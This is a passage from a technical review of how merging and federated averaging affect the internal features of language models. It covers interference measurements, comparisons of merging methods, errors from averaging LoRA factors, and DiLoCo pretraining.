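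The rule is still weak evidence that any particular feature survives. Zhou and colleagues judged the match between two lists of activations by their lengths and by the cosine between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a list has a length of 100 and a rare feature contributes a component of length 5 at right angles to the rest, losing that feature completely leaves a cosine of 0.999, even though a circuit can depend on a component of that size.

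### When merged language models break

Some merged language models fail badly, and a common explanation is interference between the tasks. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) tested this explanation by removing interference from a running model. The experiments used the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and six finetuned updates for maths, code, instruction following, safety, summarisation and translation. Zhu trained each update with three random seeds and recorded 81 predictions before collecting the data.

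The measure of interference compares four runs on the same prompt: the original model, the model with update A, the model with update B, and the model with both. For the hidden state h, meaning the activations passed from one block of layers to the next, the cross-term is

I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither)

Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 in the original model, 3 with the code update and 2 with the safety update. If the effects add, the merged model should have 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If it has 4.5, the cross-term is 0.5. Under cross-task linearity, such terms are small, and Zhu confirmed this for language models, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.98.

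When Zhu subtracted the cross-term in an early block of a two-task merge, later blocks rebuilt it to about 99% of its original size, because they still contained both updates and could produce the same interaction again. Subtracting it near the output had a lasting effect on the model's predictions.

The two-task merges worked nearly as well as the single-task models, so Zhu looked for a merge that failed. Adding all six updates, each multiplied by 1.5, reduced the average score on code prompts from 0.91 to 0.42. Subtracting the entire cross-term at the end of the prompt, a few blocks before the output, left the score unchanged for all three seeds. Subtracting it at every word and in several blocks didn't repair the model either, and made it worse for two seeds. In a 7-billion-parameter version, subtraction recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. Zhu concludes that the updates themselves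 cause the collapse and that the interaction between them only accompanies it.

Removing only a quarter of the cross-term throughout the text raised the code score for all three seeds, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, but made the model worse at predicting the single-task models' answers. Zhu does not explain this discrepancy.

Zhu then merged the same six updates in four ways. Task arithmetic adds the updates. Trimming keeps only the largest 20% of the changes in each update before adding them. TIES trims the updates, then averages only the changes that agree with the dominant sign for each weight. DARE randomly drops 90% of the changes and multiplies the rest by ten. Output interference is the gap between the merged model's predictions and those expected if the updates' effects added up, relative to the size of the updates' own effects.

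| Method | Code score | Output interference | Distance from single-task hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The method with the most output interference had the best score. This reversal arose partly because each method had its own reference for what "adding" would produce. When all four methods shared one reference, output interference was almost identical across them. In the larger model, it ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine settings, but differed little between them where the damage was worst. Distance between hidden states ranked the methods correctly or almost correctly in the failing merges at both sizes. However, four methods and three seeds are a small sample, and only one seed of the larger model met Zhu's criterion for collapse.

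*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) reports a transformer experiment with three seeds. Plain distance (the length of the weight change) also did well here, tracking the damage from merging at least as well as an interference measure based on the curvature of the loss.

FedAvg is unlikely to cause the kind of collapse Zhu studied. With six equal clients, the server multiplies each update by 1/6, which is one-ninth of 1.5. Even with a multiplier of 1, the average loss on code was only 12 points.

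Zhu's smaller model also provides little evidence about dilution. The original model scored 0.96 on the code prompts, slightly above the model finetuned on code, so an averaged model could score well even if it had lost everything its clients learned.

### Why common features come to dominate

*One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) examined individual neurons in merged translation models and found that merging suppressed features for producing particular languages, especially in the upper layers. The structure the languages share for representing meaning appeared to survive better. Merging did more harm when the original models translated into different languages. These findings fit the dilution argument but also resemble the Haseeb result, because the merged model may still represent a sentence's meaning while the layers that turn it into words in the right language fail.

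Another reason common features dominate is that adding updates counts them several times. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, split a merged update into separate directions and measured how strongly each original update acts along each one. If aᵢ is task i's response along a direction, the sum of all the updates multiplies that response by

s = 1 + (the sum of aⱼ·aᵢ over all other tasks j) / ‖aᵢ‖²

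Suppose four updates have the same response along one direction, and one of them also has an equally strong response along a direction where the others have none. The shared response has s = 4 and the unshared one has s = 1, so summing the updates makes the shared response four times as strong as the unshared one. Averaging divides both by four, to 1 and 0.25, which avoids the inflation but leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

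Singular Value Calibration shrinks the inflated directions without changing where they point, and it improved task arithmetic by 13.0%. This suggests that merged models can have the right directions in the wrong proportions, which is a milder problem than losing them. But calibration based only on weights can't distinguish useful directions from harmful ones.

Representation surgery corrects a merged model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024) found that a merged model's outputs before the classification head differ systematically from those of the individual models. For example, an image of a road sign might produce (2, 1) in the individual model and (1, 3) in the merged one. The distance between them, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, is 3, and adding (1, −2) to the merged model's output would remove it.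 The merged models performed better when this distance was smaller. *SurgeryV2* (2024) reports that the distance is larger for plain weight averaging than for task arithmetic.

A correction that uses only the merged model's activations can rearrange the information in them but can't restore what they have lost. If the correction recovers much of the accuracy, the features probably survived in a shifted form, as Haseeb and colleagues argue for FedAvg in their revised version. But the examples in the 2024 work include traffic signs and house numbers, so the evidence applies more to image classifiers than to language models.

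### Averaging low-rank adapters

Clients often can't afford to train all of a language model's weights. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each large weight matrix W₀ and train two small matrices, or factors, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so a client trains and sends only 16,000 numbers.

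The simplest federated version of LoRA averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, but the model uses their product. Suppose each factor is a single number. One client has B = 1 and A = 1, and the other has B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the clients have learned the same change. But the averaged factors are both 0, so the change disappears.

*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) gives the general formula. If client i has a share pᵢ of the weight in the average, the averaged factors produce

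Σ pᵢ²·BᵢAᵢ + Σ pᵢpⱼ·BᵢAⱼ, where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j

With ten equal clients, each client's own product BA gets a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10. The other 90 products combine one client's B with another's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* calls them "chimeric" because no client trained the two factors together. *FLoRA* (2024) warns that with many clients these products can become much larger than the real update.

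How serious this is depends on where the adapters start. For two equal clients, the error is

(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)/4

The error depends only on the differences between the clients. From a shared start of (1, 1), one client might move to (1.1, 1.1) and the other to (0.9, 0.9). The average of their products is 1.01 and the product of their averaged factors is 1, so the error is only 0.01. If the clients move half as far apart, the error falls to a quarter. If they have the same A, there is no error, because multiplying one client's B by the other's A gives the first client's own product.

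LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A at random values. If two clients start from B = 0 and A = 1 and train by plain gradient descent in very small steps, A² − B² stays at 1, so A can't change sign. If both clients reach a product of 1, they end with the same factors, B at about 0.79 and A at about 1.27. The shared start therefore rules out the (1, 1) and (−1, −1) example. Real adapters have many more parameters and are trained with other optimisers, so they have no such guarantee.

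Clients that share a pretrained model may still start from different LoRA adapters. In FedIT, an early method that applies FedAvg to LoRA, clients initialise their own adapters, according to *FLoRA*. Even when adapters start out identical, training on different data can make their factors drift apart. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) argues that multiplying two trainable factors makes LoRA more prone to this drift than full finetuning. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the errors also build up over successive rounds.

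Several methods avoid or reduce the error:

- *FLoRA* stacks the adapters side by side, which gives the exact sum of their products. The combined adapter grows with every client, so ten adapters of rank 8 make one of rank 80.
- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the factors as usual and adds the missing part to the frozen weights. In the one-number example, it adds 1 to W₀.
- *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) averages the products and then finds the closest matrix of the original rank.
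- *CFLoRA* gives all clients a common mask that makes averaging the factors exact.

Compression can delete a mechanism that only one client has learned, whereas ordinary averaging would only dilute it. Suppose nine of ten clients learn the same change with a strength of 1, and the tenth learns an unrelated change of the same strength. In the average, the two changes have strengths of 0.9 and 0.1. If the adapter has room for only one direction, the closest approximation to this average keeps the first change and deletes the second. *FraQ* (2026) objects instead that decomposing the full matrix takes the server a lot of computation, and proposes a compression method that needs less.

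### Language models pretrained by infrequent averaging

Averaging is also used in pretraining when the computers are too far apart to exchange updates after every step. In DiLoCo, each worker trains a full copy of the model for H steps. The server then averages the changes, treats the result as a single gradient and applies it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. If H is 100, the workers communicate about a hundredth as often as in ordinary training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes DiLoCo as an adaptation of FedAvg and notes that results get worse with more workers or more local steps, because the copies drift further apart.

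All the workers start each round from the same weights, but in the early rounds those weights are random or barely trained. Cross-task linearity was weaker with less pretraining, so it may not describe those rounds well. On the other hand, if the workers receive random parts of the same text collection, their data are IID, and no worker has to preserve knowledge missing from the others' data.

Improvements to the averaging step suggest that a plain average may not use everything the copies contain. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) cites work that treats this step as model merging and replaces the average with Iso-C, a merging method that adjusts the strengths of an update's directions. With Iso-C, DiLoCo could use more workers with less loss of quality. Over-counting may therefore matter in pretraining too, although better performance doesn't show which features Iso-C preserves.

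*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) makes the clearest claim of internal damage, based on nanochat, a small open-source chat model. After pretraining with DiLoCo, the model learned poorly from dialogue data, even when the workers went back to exchanging updates at every step, and it scored near zero on later tests. The model trained in the ordinary way was also weak, scoring 5.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The paper suggests that the workers' representations drifted apart and that averaging left incoherent internal states, even though the model still predicted text well. The loss curves can't distinguish this hypothesis from other explanations, such as optimiser settings that left the weights hard to train further.

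There appears to be no circuit or sparse-autoencoder study of a language model trained with FedAvg or DiLoCo. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to merge language models, but applies them to the weight updates instead of the activations. The method improves test scores but doesn't show which of the parent models' features remain after merging.

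Researchers could test cross-task linearity on individual features by finetuning ten copies of a language model, one of them on legal text, and using a single sparse autoencoder to measure how strongly each feature responds before and after averaging. If cross-task linearity applies, features strengthened only in the legal copy should keep about a tenth of the increase. If many of them vanish or change direction instead, the rule holds for whole layers but fails for the features that matter to one client.
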